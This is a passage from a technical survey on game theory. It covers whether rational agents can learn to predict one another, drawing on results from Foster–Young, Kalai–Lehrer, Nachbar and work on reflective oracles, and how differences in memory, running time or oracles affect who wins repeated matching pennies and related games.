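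These results concern the hardest games, in which the number of moves grows with the length of the game, and they do not establish how large c is. The travelling salesman result that Assos and colleagues use rules out only approximations within about 0.2% of the shortest trip, so an efficient optimiser might still earn most of what the best plan earns. Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for several special cases, including games with two moves per player and learners with a small memory. In zero-sum games, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an optimiser who plays a best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round earns a total within the learner's regret bound of what the best possible plan earns.

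A learner should not rely on this hardness for protection. An optimiser can compute a Stackelberg strategy efficiently by linear programming, and the plan that earned 9,900 units in the example changed moves only once.

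## Can rational agents learn to predict one another at all?

Two players may fail to forecast each other even if they have unlimited computing time, see every past move and always choose the best move given their beliefs. This can happen because each player's forecast changes its own play, which the other player is trying to forecast.

A forecast is good here if its probabilities are close to the opponent's actual choice probabilities, which is a stricter standard than calibration.

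### Certainty defeats itself

In matching pennies, a matcher who is sure that the opponent will show tails also shows tails. An opponent who forecasts well expects this and shows heads, so the matcher's forecast was wrong. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), point out that this happens whenever a forecast makes one move strictly better than the other. The player then makes that move for certain, a good forecaster expects it, and the reply is also certain. But no two certain moves in this game are best responses to each other. So if both players forecast well, at least one must randomise, and a rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff.

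The equilibrium of matching pennies, in which both players flip fair coins, meets this requirement. It is harder to explain how players who start with other beliefs would reach this equilibrium.

### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer explained how Bayesian players can learn to predict one another. Each player starts with a probability for each strategy the others might use and updates these probabilities after every round. The players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, give later rounds less weight, and play a best response to their beliefs. The crucial condition is that these beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives the strategies the others actually use a positive probability, however small.

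Kalai and Lehrer proved that each player's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities. After some finite time, the players also behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The surprise argument from the third section explains the first part. If a player gives the opponent's true strategy an initial probability w, the player's total extra surprise is at most log₂(1/w) bits on average, so the extra surprise per round shrinks to zero. The argument still works if the opponent reacts to the player's moves, because a strategy specifies those reactions.

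The second part follows because each player best-responds to forecasts that are now nearly correct. Players may remain wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes, so the theorem guarantees only that the observed play resembles that of an equilibrium.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small example that meets the condition. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other cooperates until some round t, which may be infinite, or until somebody defects, and defects from then on. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to the values of t, its best response is also a strategy of this form.

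For instance, take the payoffs from the first section and let each round count for 90% as much as the one before. Suppose a player knows that the other player will cooperate now, and thinks the other player will either start defecting in the next round or cooperate forever. The player should defect now if it thinks the chance of defection in the next round is above about 85%, and otherwise cooperate. The two players either cooperate forever or defect forever from some round on.

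Adding tit-for-tat to the possible strategies makes the example fail. After a first defection, the player can no longer be sure that the other will defect for ever. If the player gives tit-for-tat a probability of more than 1 in 18, cooperating again is better than defecting for ever. But no strategy on the original list returns to cooperation, and tit-for-tat does so only after the other player has cooperated, so the best response is no longer among the strategies that the players consider possible.

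### Nachbar's objection

John Nachbar argued in papers from 1997 and 2005 that this difficulty is typical. Foster and Young illustrate his point with players who each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed, unknown probability. A player who initially considers all values of that probability equally likely, and then sees h heads in n rounds, forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2).

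The table shows what happens in matching pennies if both players care only about the present round and show heads when they are indifferent. Both showed heads in round 1:

| Round | Matcher's forecast of heads | Opponent's move | Opponent's forecast of heads | Matcher's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | T | 67% | H |
| 3 | 50% | T | 75% | H |
| 4 | 40% | T | 80% | T |
| 5 | 33% | T | 67% | T |
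| 6 | 29% | T | 57% | T |
| 7 | 25% | H | 50% | T |

The forecasts lie between 25% and 80%, although the record of play determines every move. Neither player uses a fixed probability, so each player's real strategy is not among those the other considers possible. Neither ever learns to forecast the other. Over a long game, however, each player's frequency of heads approaches one half, so an observer who only counted moves might conclude that they had learned the equilibrium.

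Nachbar's theorem applies to repeated games in which no player has a move that is always at least as good as every other, and in which the payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed move is below its minmax payoff. In matching pennies these payoffs are −1 and 0. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise the result, no set of strategies can meet all of the following conditions:

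- **Learnability:** each player learns to forecast the moves of an opponent who uses a strategy from the set.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the set also contains simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Purity:** for every strategy in the set that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
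- **Consistency:** the set always contains a nearly best response to a player's beliefs.

Suppose that the matcher has a nearly best response in the set. By purity, some deterministic strategy makes only moves that this response was fairly likely to make, and we can assume the matcher uses it. By symmetry, the set also contains the strategy that always shows the side of the coin opposite the matcher's. If the opponent uses that strategy, the matcher loses every round. But by learnability, the matcher comes to forecast the opponent's moves and could then win every round by changing its own, so its strategy was not a nearly best response.

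Each condition seems reasonable on its own. A player who thinks a strategy possible has little reason to rule out the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Purity is less obviously reasonable than the other conditions, and the constructive reply to Nachbar drops it.

### A game with uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's theorem assumes restrictions on what players believe. Foster and Young made the players uncertain about each other's payoffs, which let them prove an impossibility result for all beliefs and all ways of learning from past moves.

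In their example, the players of matching pennies buy each other prizes instead of paying money. If both coins show heads, the opponent buys the matcher an ice cream cone. If both show tails, the opponent buys the matcher a milk shake. If the coins differ, the matcher buys the opponent a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Each player knows how much they like each prize but not how much the other player likes it.

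The general version starts with the payoffs of a zero-sum game such as matching pennies. Before the first round, each payoff gets a small random adjustment between −λ/2 and λ/2, drawn from a continuous distribution. The players know the distribution, but each learns only its own payoffs, which stay the same throughout the game.

Foster and Young assume that after every possible history, each player's strategy maximises its expected payoff given its forecasts. Players must discount future payoffs, but may do so by any amount. They may forecast by any method, Bayesian or not, but can use only past moves and what everybody knew at the start. A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between its forecasts and the opponent's true probabilities tends to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts.

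The theorem states that if λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to come close to Nash equilibrium.

The reason is easiest to see for players who care only about the present round. Suppose that the matcher's payoffs are:

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | 1.03 | −1.01 |
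| **Matcher shows tails** | −0.98 | 1.01 |

If q is its forecast of heads, it is indifferent only if

1.03q − 1.01(1 − q) = −0.98q + 1.01(1 − q),

which gives q = 202/403, or about 0.50124. Any other forecast makes one move strictly better. But ten rounds of matching pennies have only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible records, so after ten rounds the matcher's method can produce at most about a million different forecasts. The payoffs come from a continuous distribution, so the probability that they make any of these forecasts exactly right for indifference is zero. The same is true after every other number of rounds. Neither player ever randomises, and, as we saw, they cannot both forecast well if neither randomises.

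Players who care about the future need a longer argument. They might follow each other's moves in a predictable way without randomising, and their indifference depends on later rounds as well as the present one. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that for a set of payoffs with positive probability, both players have some chance of learning to predict. Then for any number m, some history of play leaves both able to forecast the next m rounds almost perfectly, with high probability.
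2. Either player could flip a fair coin for ever and expect at least −λ/2 per round, so its chosen strategy must promise at least that much. Because the game is nearly zero-sum, the two payoffs in a round add up to at most λ. With nearly correct forecasts, neither player can therefore expect more than a small multiple of λ.
3. If a player were almost certain to show heads in one of the m rounds, the other would foresee it, win about 1 unit in that round and flip coins afterwards. When λ is small, this is more than step 2 allows. Both players must therefore randomise in all m rounds.
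4. A player who randomises in all these rounds must be indifferent between showing heads m times and showing tails m times, followed in either case by the best continuation. If m is large, discounting makes the continuation nearly worthless. The difference between the two expected payoffs then always rises when showing heads becomes more valuable, so it is zero for at most one value. A continuous distribution gives this value probability zero, and there are only countably many histories at which it could matter.

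When λ is small, every Nash equilibrium of the game also requires both players to randomise in every round, so a similar argument rules out convergence to equilibrium. How small λ has to be depends on how patient the players are, because a patient player gives little weight to any single round.

Foster and Young extend the result beyond zero-sum games. If normally distributed errors disturb the payoffs of any finite game, there is a positive probability that at least one player never learns to predict the others. The probability need not be 1, because the errors must first produce a game that resembles matching pennies.

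Better beliefs would not help players predict each other. If each player's forecast correctly averages over all the payoffs the opponent might have, given the moves so far, the forecasts converge to Nash equilibria of the game. But they can still be wrong about nearly every individual opponent. For example, a forecast of about a 50% chance of heads can be correct on average across possible opponents even though nearly every one is certain to show heads or certain to show tails.

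The theorem depends on perfect rationality. If the opponent flips a fair coin, the matcher in the example expects 0.01 from heads and 0.015 from tails. If the matcher also flips a coin, it expects 0.0025 less per round than if it always played tails. Two players who tolerated losses of this size could both flip coins and forecast each other correctly forever. Foster and Young's players cannot, because even the smallest difference in expected payoff makes them choose the better move with certainty.

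### An oracle for mutual prediction

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would be more useful if we had a large set of strategies that contained the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Finding such a set is called the grain of truth problem.

The obvious candidate, the set of all strategies that a program can compute, fails because the best response to beliefs about all of them, such as beliefs based on Solomonoff's method from the third section, is not computable. A player who used that response would therefore fall outside the set. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why adding the missing strategy does not solve the problem. If the second player expands its beliefs to include the first player's best response, its own best response changes. The first player then has to include that new response in its beliefs, which changes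 its best response again, and so on. The right set has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best responses to beliefs about it.

Simulation leads to a similar regress. If each player predicts the other's next move by running the other's program, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way to cut through the regress in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle in this sense is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind in one step. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can use the oracle themselves. A question consists of a program T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T shows heads on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle must follow these rules:

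- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

Some programs run for ever without giving an answer. The oracle may then assign the missing probability to heads, to tails or partly to each, as long as its answers are consistent.

The oracle can avoid a contradiction because it is free to randomise. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will show heads with probability greater than 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program shows heads with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so a would be 1 and the program would never show heads. If 1 − a were below 1/2, a would have to be 0 and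 the program would always show heads. Only a = 1/2 is consistent, so the program behaves like a fair coin and the oracle gives no false answer about it.

*Reflective Oracles* shows that a reflective oracle can be used to find a Nash equilibrium of any finite game. Conversely, for certain finite sets of questions, the paper constructs a game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers to all of them.

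A player can use the oracle to choose a best response. Take matching pennies with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, and suppose the matcher cares only about the present round. If V(H) and V(T) are the expected payoffs of heads and tails, the matcher writes a program that shows heads with probability

½ · [V(H) − V(T) + 1],

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If its forecast of heads is 60%, V(H) is 0.6 and V(T) is 0.4, so the probability is 0.6. The oracle answers yes and the matcher shows heads. If its forecast is exactly 50%, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. The matcher may then follow either answer, since both moves are equally good. In this way players can end up randomising even though each of them only ever asks for a best move.

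### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later proved that a version of that solution meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. The earlier paper had only suggested this.

The set of strategies that a program can compute with access to one particular reflective oracle includes every ordinary computable strategy. It also includes a mixture of all the strategies in the set. For each strategy in the set, the mixture gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. A player can use this mixture as its belief about an opponent, and the best response to that belief is also in the set because a program with the oracle can compute it.

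If all players hold such beliefs and play best responses, each has a grain of truth about the others. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in every computable repeated game, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to play heads and tails with roughly equal probability.

They also allow for players who do not know what game they are playing. A Bayesian player may then never learn, because it avoids moves that it wrongly believes will do permanent damage. They solve this problem with Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. This makes the player explore enough to learn. If all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that a given player's strategy is nearly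 a best response tends to 1.

Accurate forecasts do not determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two players who use Thompson sampling may not end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

### How the construction escapes the impossibility results

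Wyeth and colleagues explain that their set of strategies meets all of Nachbar's conditions except purity. To show that purity fails, they number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and construct a strategy that queries the oracle in round t about whether program t would show heads, then shows the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set comes from some program, say number 57, and the new strategy is certain to make a different move in round 57. So no deterministic strategy in the set makes only moves the new strategy might make.

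Nachbar's argument needed purity because it replaced a player's strategy with a deterministic one that the opponent could counter in every round. If a player randomises with the help of the oracle, the set may contain no such replacement.

Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because Wyeth and colleagues consider only payoffs that a program can compute. There are only countably many computable numbers, so a continuous distribution almost never produces one. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs, because it determines how programs that never produce an output are treated. Wyeth and colleagues argue that it can therefore make the expected payoffs of heads and tails exactly equal, so that players can rationally randomise.

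The two theorems are compatible because Foster and Young's covers almost all payoffs, and the games that Wyeth and colleagues study are among the exceptions. Restricting payoffs to computable numbers excludes little in practice, since every number with finitely many digits is computable. A much stronger assumption is that some device adjusts the players' beliefs until they are exactly indifferent.

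All the players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers where the definition doesn't fix the answer. If a game has several equilibria, a shared oracle can determine which one everyone expects, but players with different oracles might expect different ones. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how assuming a shared oracle could be justified in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

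Kalai and Lehrer wanted to explain how players who begin with different beliefs learn to play an equilibrium. The players in the construction may have different beliefs about each other's strategies, but they already share a device that resolves every circular question about what the others will do. This limits what we can learn from the construction about strangers.

### Limit-computable strategies

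No program can answer all of a reflective oracle's questions correctly. But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the correct answer. Written out, a function f is limit-computable if there is a computable function φ with

φ(x, k) → f(x) as k → ∞.

We can stop the program at any step k and use its current guess. If it has run long enough, the guess is close to the right answer, but we don't know how long that takes.

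The opponent from the first section who shows heads in round k if program k eventually stops is limit-computable in this sense. To approximate its move, we run program k and guess tails until it stops, then switch to heads. We will be wrong for only a finite time, but while the guess is tails, we cannot tell whether it is final.

Leike and colleagues approximate a reflective oracle by searching through partial ones. They list all possible questions, and at stage k a candidate oracle answers the first k, giving each a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. They test the candidate by running the programs in these questions for k steps and checking whether its answers break any of the rules. A candidate that passes may fail at a later stage, when the programs have run for longer. The successive candidates found by the search converge to a reflective oracle.

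At stage 10, each of ten questions has 1,025 possible probabilities, so there are 1,025¹⁰ (about 10³⁰) candidates. The search does not have to visit them all, but the number shows that we can know an approximation exists and still know little about how much computation it takes to find.

A real player therefore cannot necessarily use a limit-computable strategy. The player has to move at some point, and if it stops the approximation too early, it follows a different strategy from the one in the theorem. The players also need an unknown number of rounds before their play comes close to an equilibrium, and more computing time per move would not reduce that number.

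An efficient version of the result would need a set of efficient strategies that includes nearly best responses to players' beliefs about one another, and forecasts that become accurate within a realistic number of rounds. The set cannot contain every efficient strategy, weighted by program length as in Solomonoff's method, because some of those strategies use secure generators, and no efficient player could then compute the forecasts. Nobody has ruled out a smaller set that is still rich enough to be interesting, but neither Leike and colleagues nor Wyeth and colleagues construct one.

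The link with Nash equilibria is another reason for caution. A fast method for answering a reflective oracle's questions about efficient programs would also find equilibria quickly, and computer scientists believe no method can do this in general.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents described so far form beliefs about the other players but treat their own choices as separate from the world they are predicting. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by having agents form beliefs about whole universes. A universe is a program that generates everything the agent does and observes, including the effects of other agents' moves.

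An agent of this kind learns from its own actions. Suppose that it considers two universes equally likely. In one, the other player runs the same program and always makes the same move. In the other, the two players flip separate coins. In both, the agent itself shows heads half the time. Before it moves, it forecasts a 50% chance that the other player will show heads. If it decides to show heads, its forecast rises to

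½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 75%.

If the agent decides to show tails, the forecast falls to 25%. The agent's move is evidence about the other player's move, though it does not cause it. Once the moves differ in a round, the agent can rule out the universe with identical programs, and its own choice no longer affects the forecast.

Meulemans and colleagues claim that such agents can make consistent mutual predictions and so achieve an "infinite-order theory of mind", in which each agent correctly models the other's model of itself, and so on without end. Their main theorem is that if an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about its universe, its predictions of its own and others' future behaviour converge to the true probabilities. This extends the convergence result behind Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to agents who also predict themselves.

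The condition is harder to check than in ordinary learning because the true universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs. If we change the agent's initial beliefs to give the true universe a higher probability, we may also change which universe is true. The claim therefore depends on constructing a suitable set of universes, which Meulemans and colleagues do in two ways.

One uses reflective oracles again. The other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about a single forecaster, a weighted mixture of all programs that can use the device. Given a sequence of bits, it says whether this forecaster gives the next bit a probability above p. The forecaster thus makes predictions about programs that rely on the forecaster's own predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent device of this kind exists. They compare the two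 as follows:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Programs that never answer** | The oracle may assign their probability arbitrarily | They add nothing to the forecast |
| **Agents' initial beliefs** | May differ | Must be the same for all |
| **Planning** | Any distance into the future | A limited number of steps for each action |

The inductor is closer to an ordinary forecaster, but its agents must agree on more. Two agents who start with identical beliefs and consult the same device already have much of what they need to understand each other. The result shows that agents can predict each other without contradiction, but not that agents who developed separately would do so.

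Correct forecasts also do not guarantee good decisions. An agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead relies on a forecast of its own behaviour after those steps. Meulemans and colleagues need a further condition on the agent's forecasts after unexpected actions to prove that it comes to act as well as one that plans without limit. They show that the kind of mixture they use violates this condition. Agents that plan further and further ahead over time avoid the problem.

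The surprise argument implies that the agents may need relatively few rounds to learn if a short program describes the true universe. But the argument covers only the number of observations. It assumes that the agent can consult the inductor without using any computation, and the inductor's definition does not require its answers to be computable.

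## Does the agent with more computing power win?

The players in the previous section all consulted the same idealised device. Real players often differ in how much they remember, how fast they run or how long a pattern they can follow. Whether the stronger player benefits depends on which resource it has more of and how large the gap is.

### Memory

Economists often model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, was among the first to do so. Each state prescribes a move, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's latest move. Tit-for-tat needs two states and starts in state 1:

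| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

An automaton with n states can also ignore its opponent and repeat any cycle of up to n moves.

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much larger a player's automaton must be to profit from the opponent's limits in an endless zero-sum game. Before the first round, each player picks an automaton, possibly at random. Its payoff is the long-run average per round. If the smaller player has n states and the larger one Q(n), two results hold:

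- If ln Q(n)/n tends to zero as n grows, the larger player's advantage disappears. Average payoffs approach those of the single-round equilibrium, which are 0 in matching pennies.
- If Q(n) is at least exp(c·n·ln n), for a suitable constant c, the larger player can exploit the smaller one completely. In matching pennies, it wins all but a finite number of rounds.

The first result covers every polynomial, so even n¹⁰⁰ states bring no advantage in the limit.

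The smaller player defends itself by flipping n coins before the game and repeating the results as a cycle for ever. An opponent with unlimited memory would know the cycle after n rounds. A finite automaton, however, carries nothing from one cycle to the next except the state it is in. If we fix the state in which it begins a cycle, its moves amount to guesses about fair coins, and it wins half the rounds on average. What it learned in earlier cycles can help it only to begin in a luckier state. By a standard inequality, the luckiest of Q starting states wins on average at most

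√(2 ln Q / n)

per round in matching pennies. The table shows this bound when the larger player has the square of the smaller player's number of states:

| Smaller player's states | Larger player's states | Larger player's average winnings per round, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 0.007 |
| 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 0.0003 |

Ben-Porath's larger player wins almost every round by guessing which automaton it faces. It assumes that its opponent is the first in a list of all n-state automata, and plays the moves that would beat that automaton. After a loss, it moves on to the next automaton consistent with the play so far. The list is finite, so the player loses only finitely many rounds.

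This takes a very large automaton. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, calculates that the method uses n²ⁿ⁺²·2ⁿ states in matching pennies, which is about 10²⁵ for n = 10, but proves that 2ⁿ states multiplied by some polynomial in n are enough. To never lose again, a player needs to know only how the opponent continues after the opponent loses a round, so it can treat all automata that behave alike on a losing streak as a single case. Grouping them this way makes the player lose track of the opponent's exact state, so Makarov puts many copies of each case in random order and shows that some order works against every opponent. With the constants in the proof, about 900 million states are enough to beat every 10-state automaton.

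Nearly 2ⁿ states are also necessary. Suppose the smaller automaton repeats a cycle of n moves. To win every round from some point on, the larger automaton must repeat a loop of states that produces the same moves. As long as it keeps winning, each state has only one successor, so the loops for two different cycles cannot share a state. About 2ⁿ/n cycles differ in more than their starting point and do not just repeat a shorter pattern, and each needs a loop of at least n states. For n = 10, there are 99 such cycles, so the larger automaton needs at least 990 states.

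An automaton with 2ⁿ states needs only n bits of working memory to record which state it is in. The larger player, despite its exponential number of states, therefore needs only roughly enough working memory to write down the smaller player's cycle. Even ordinary record-keeping takes many states. *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (Liu and Halpern, 2023) simulates a poacher and a ranger who choose among several sites, each playing a best response to a limited store of observations about the other. With five sites, a player that stores up to 100 observations has about 480 million states.

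In Liu and Halpern's poaching game, having more memory did not make players win. When both players had plenty, their play approached the equilibrium. With little memory, the poacher came closer to visiting each site in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino there, as did most people who played the game online. What a player stored also mattered, since giving extra weight to sites where things had gone badly could raise its payoff.

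### Running time

As the second section mentioned, a player with more time than its opponent can manage with fewer random bits. Budinich and Fortnow show this for two unequal players in a game of n rounds of matching pennies:

- The fast player can take at most on the order of nᵏ steps and has nᵟ random bits, for some fixed k and δ.
- The slow player can take any polynomial number of steps, but has only M log n random bits, for some constant M.

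Both players are circuits, with a separate circuit for each n. Each circuit can therefore have information about games of length n built in, without having to compute it. Complexity theorists call this information advice.

The slow player's seed has only about nᴹ possible values. In a game of a million rounds with M = 4, the seed is 80 bits long and has about 10²⁴ possible values. An opponent with enough time could try them all, but one limited to n³ steps can take only 10¹⁸ steps. The slow player can therefore use a generator that takes more steps to run than the opponent has in total.

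The fast player cannot use a seed that short, because its opponent could search all of them. It uses an ordinary cryptographic generator, which it can run quickly but which must withstand attackers with far more time, and this requires the longer seed.

For any fixed ε, neither player can then gain more than ε per round by switching strategy, once n is large enough. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, that some problem solvable in exponential time has no circuits much smaller than exponential size, and that M is large enough compared with k. The slow player's extra time lets it use fewer random bits but doesn't raise its payoff, since both players earn about 0.

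### Strategies that only one player can compute

Players can differ in what they can compute even if both have unlimited time. In *Unpredictability of complex (pure) strategies*, Hu (2014) lets each player use any strategy that a program with access to that player's oracle can compute. If both players have the same oracle and cannot randomise, matching pennies has no equilibrium, because each could compute the other's strategy and win every round against it, and they cannot both win.

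An equilibrium exists if each player can produce sequences that the other cannot predict, a condition that Hu's thesis, *Essays in Pure and Applied Game Theory* (2009), calls mutual complexity. For example, each player's oracle could be its own endless record of coin flips. Neither player can compute the other's record, so each can safely follow its own when choosing moves.

According to the thesis, a player whose moves fail some statistical tests for randomness may still be playing an equilibrium strategy. An economist who finds a slight pattern in someone's play therefore cannot conclude that an opponent could have exploited it.

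Hu proves that if one player's oracle is sufficiently more complex than the other's, there is an equilibrium in which the stronger player fully exploits the weaker one. Ben-Porath's guess-and-check method shows how this can happen. Suppose the weaker player uses ordinary programs and the stronger one has an oracle that can determine whether any program eventually stops. The stronger player goes through all programs in order, using the oracle to skip any that will never produce a next move. If the current program will produce one, the player computes that move and plays the winning reply, going on to the next program after a loss. It reaches the weaker player's program after finitely many losses and wins every round from then on. Without the oracle, it could wait forever for a program that never produces a move.

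### Longer and shorter patterns

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) measures computing power by the length of the pattern a player can repeat. Before the first round, each player commits to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats one block forever. The player's computing power determines the exact length of this block, called the period. Neither player reacts to the other's moves.

Li and Deng consider two players whose periods grow without limit while the ratio between them tends to one. The players are in equilibrium if the most either could gain by switching to another sequence tends to zero. Li and Deng prove that such players can reach equilibrium in every two-player game if and only if their periods eventually always differ. If the periods are equal, some games, such as matching pennies, have no equilibrium.

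Their example, which counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, has a matcher with period 2 and an opponent with period 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matcher (HT)** | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| **Opponent (HTT)** | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| **Matcher's payoff** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Over six rounds, each of the matcher's two positions meets each of the opponent's three positions exactly once, so the matcher cannot tailor a move to a particular opposing move. Both of its positions face heads once and tails twice, so its best block is TT, which wins 2/3 of the rounds instead of 1/2. The opponent cannot gain, because the matcher shows heads and tails equally often. The possible gain shrinks with longer periods. If the opponent's block has 50 heads and 51 tails and the matcher's period is 100, the matcher can gain only 1/202 per round.

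When both players have period 2, their first positions always meet, and so do their second positions. If both play HT, the matcher wins every round, but the opponent could win every round by switching to TH. The matcher would then want to switch to TH as well. For any two sequences with equal periods, at least one player wins no more than half the rounds and could win them all by changing its block, so its possible gain is at least 1/2.

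More computing power does not guarantee an advantage. Li and Deng's more general theorem requires the periods' greatest common divisor to become negligible compared with the shorter period. Nearly equal periods meet this condition because any common divisor also divides their difference, so 1,000 and 1,010 can share a divisor of at most 10. But periods of 1,000 and 2,000 have a common divisor of 1,000, which is too large for the theorem to apply. In that case, a player with twice the power has no stable advantage. It could win every round by responding to each move in the weaker player's block, but the weaker player could then swap heads and tails in its block and win every round instead.

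The equilibria also depend on forcing players to use their full power, so a player with period 3 cannot simply repeat HT, which has period 2. Li and Deng show that if players may choose shorter periods, matching pennies never has an equilibrium, and one player can always gain at least 1/3 per round by changing strategy. The player with the longer period can adopt the other's period and win every round. This raises its payoff by at least 1/3 unless it already wins more than 2/3 of the time. If it does, the other player wins less than 1/3 of the time and can swap heads and tails to win more than 2/3.

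Even with equal periods, an equilibrium would exist if players could choose their blocks by secret coin flips, since no block wins more than half the rounds on average against a random one. Ben-Porath lets players choose their automata at random. Li and Deng leave randomness out because AI agents usually compute their random numbers from a fixed seed. But if the seed is secret, moves computed from it can be as hard to forecast as coin flips, as explained in the first section. The lack of an equilibrium therefore applies mainly to players who can see each other's sequences, and much less to players who merely have equal power.

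Li and Deng interpret their result as a reversal of the no-trade theorem. Roughly, under that theorem, rational agents who start with the same beliefs do not trade on private information, because an offer to trade reveals what the other side needs to know. Li and Deng treat an equilibrium as the absence of trade, and they count the "persistent strategic adjustments" that occur when there is no equilibrium as a form of trade. On this reading, agents trade if they are identical but not if they differ slightly.

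The model gives little support for this interpretation. Its players don't trade or see prices, and they commit once and never adjust. The lack of an equilibrium means that, whatever the players choose, at least one could have done better by choosing differently. It doesn't mean that they keep changing their moves. Li and Deng also compare their players to language models, whose weights stay fixed during use. But a language model can still respond to an opponent's earlier moves if they appear in its input, while a player in this model cannot.

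### Contests that reward computation directly

In the games discussed so far, computing power matters only because it helps a player predict others or avoid being predicted. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) studies games that reward computation itself, as Bitcoin does by paying "miners" for solving cryptographic puzzles.

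In the nth game of their sequence, both players receive the same log₂ n puzzles. Puzzle i gives the output of a one-way function on a random input of i·log₂ n bits, and the player has to find an input that produces it. Whoever solves more puzzles wins 1 unit from the other. For n = 1,024 there are ten puzzles, with inputs of 10, 20, 30 bits and so on. Trying every input takes about a thousand attempts for the first puzzle, a million for the second and a billion for the third.

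Assuming exponentially hard one-way functions exist, this game has no equilibrium when players may use any polynomial amount of time. A player whose running time is at most nʳ will almost never solve more than 60r puzzles once n is large. Its opponent can solve 60r + 1 by trying every input, which takes about n⁶⁰ʳ⁺² steps and is still polynomial. The first player can then reply with an even slower program, and so on without end, as in a game where two people each name a whole number and the larger number wins.

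The arms race depends on puzzles of graded difficulty. Halpern and colleagues also describe a version with a single puzzle whose input has n bits. No efficient player can solve it with more than negligible probability. If we ignore negligible gains, both players can submit a random string, and neither has a reason to use more time.

A fixed and equal time limit does not guarantee an equilibrium either. In another of their games, each player has T steps in which to play one round of matching pennies and then print as many characters as it can. The player who prints more gets a bonus of 1. Generating a random bit takes at least one step, so a player who randomises could switch to a fixed move that does at least as well in matching pennies and use the time saved to print another character. But if neither player randomises, the loser of matching pennies could do better by changing its move. So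 no pair of strategies is stable, and some player can always gain about 1 by switching. The rock-paper-scissors example from the first section has no equilibrium for a similar reason.

### How large an advantage has to be

In the prediction games where players can keep a secret, a player with a moderate advantage in computing power gains little or nothing from it, but one with a large enough advantage wins almost every round. The advantage needed depends mainly on the length of the weaker player's secret.

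Lengthening the secret seed takes much less computation than searching the extra seeds, as long as the generator has no weakness that makes a search unnecessary. Four more random bits multiply the number of possible seeds by 16, which more than offsets an opponent becoming ten times faster. The weaker player's own limits still restrict this defence. An automaton with n states cannot repeat a cycle of more than n moves, and a player with very little time may be unable to run a secure generator at all.

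A longer secret gives no protection in the puzzle contest, because the payoff depends on how many puzzles each player solves, not on what it knows about the other. A small advantage in computing power may still be worthless. With n = 1,024, each further puzzle takes a player that tries every input about a thousand times as long as the one before, so a player twice as fast as its opponent will usually only tie.

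## Can agents that cannot forecast one another still cooperate?

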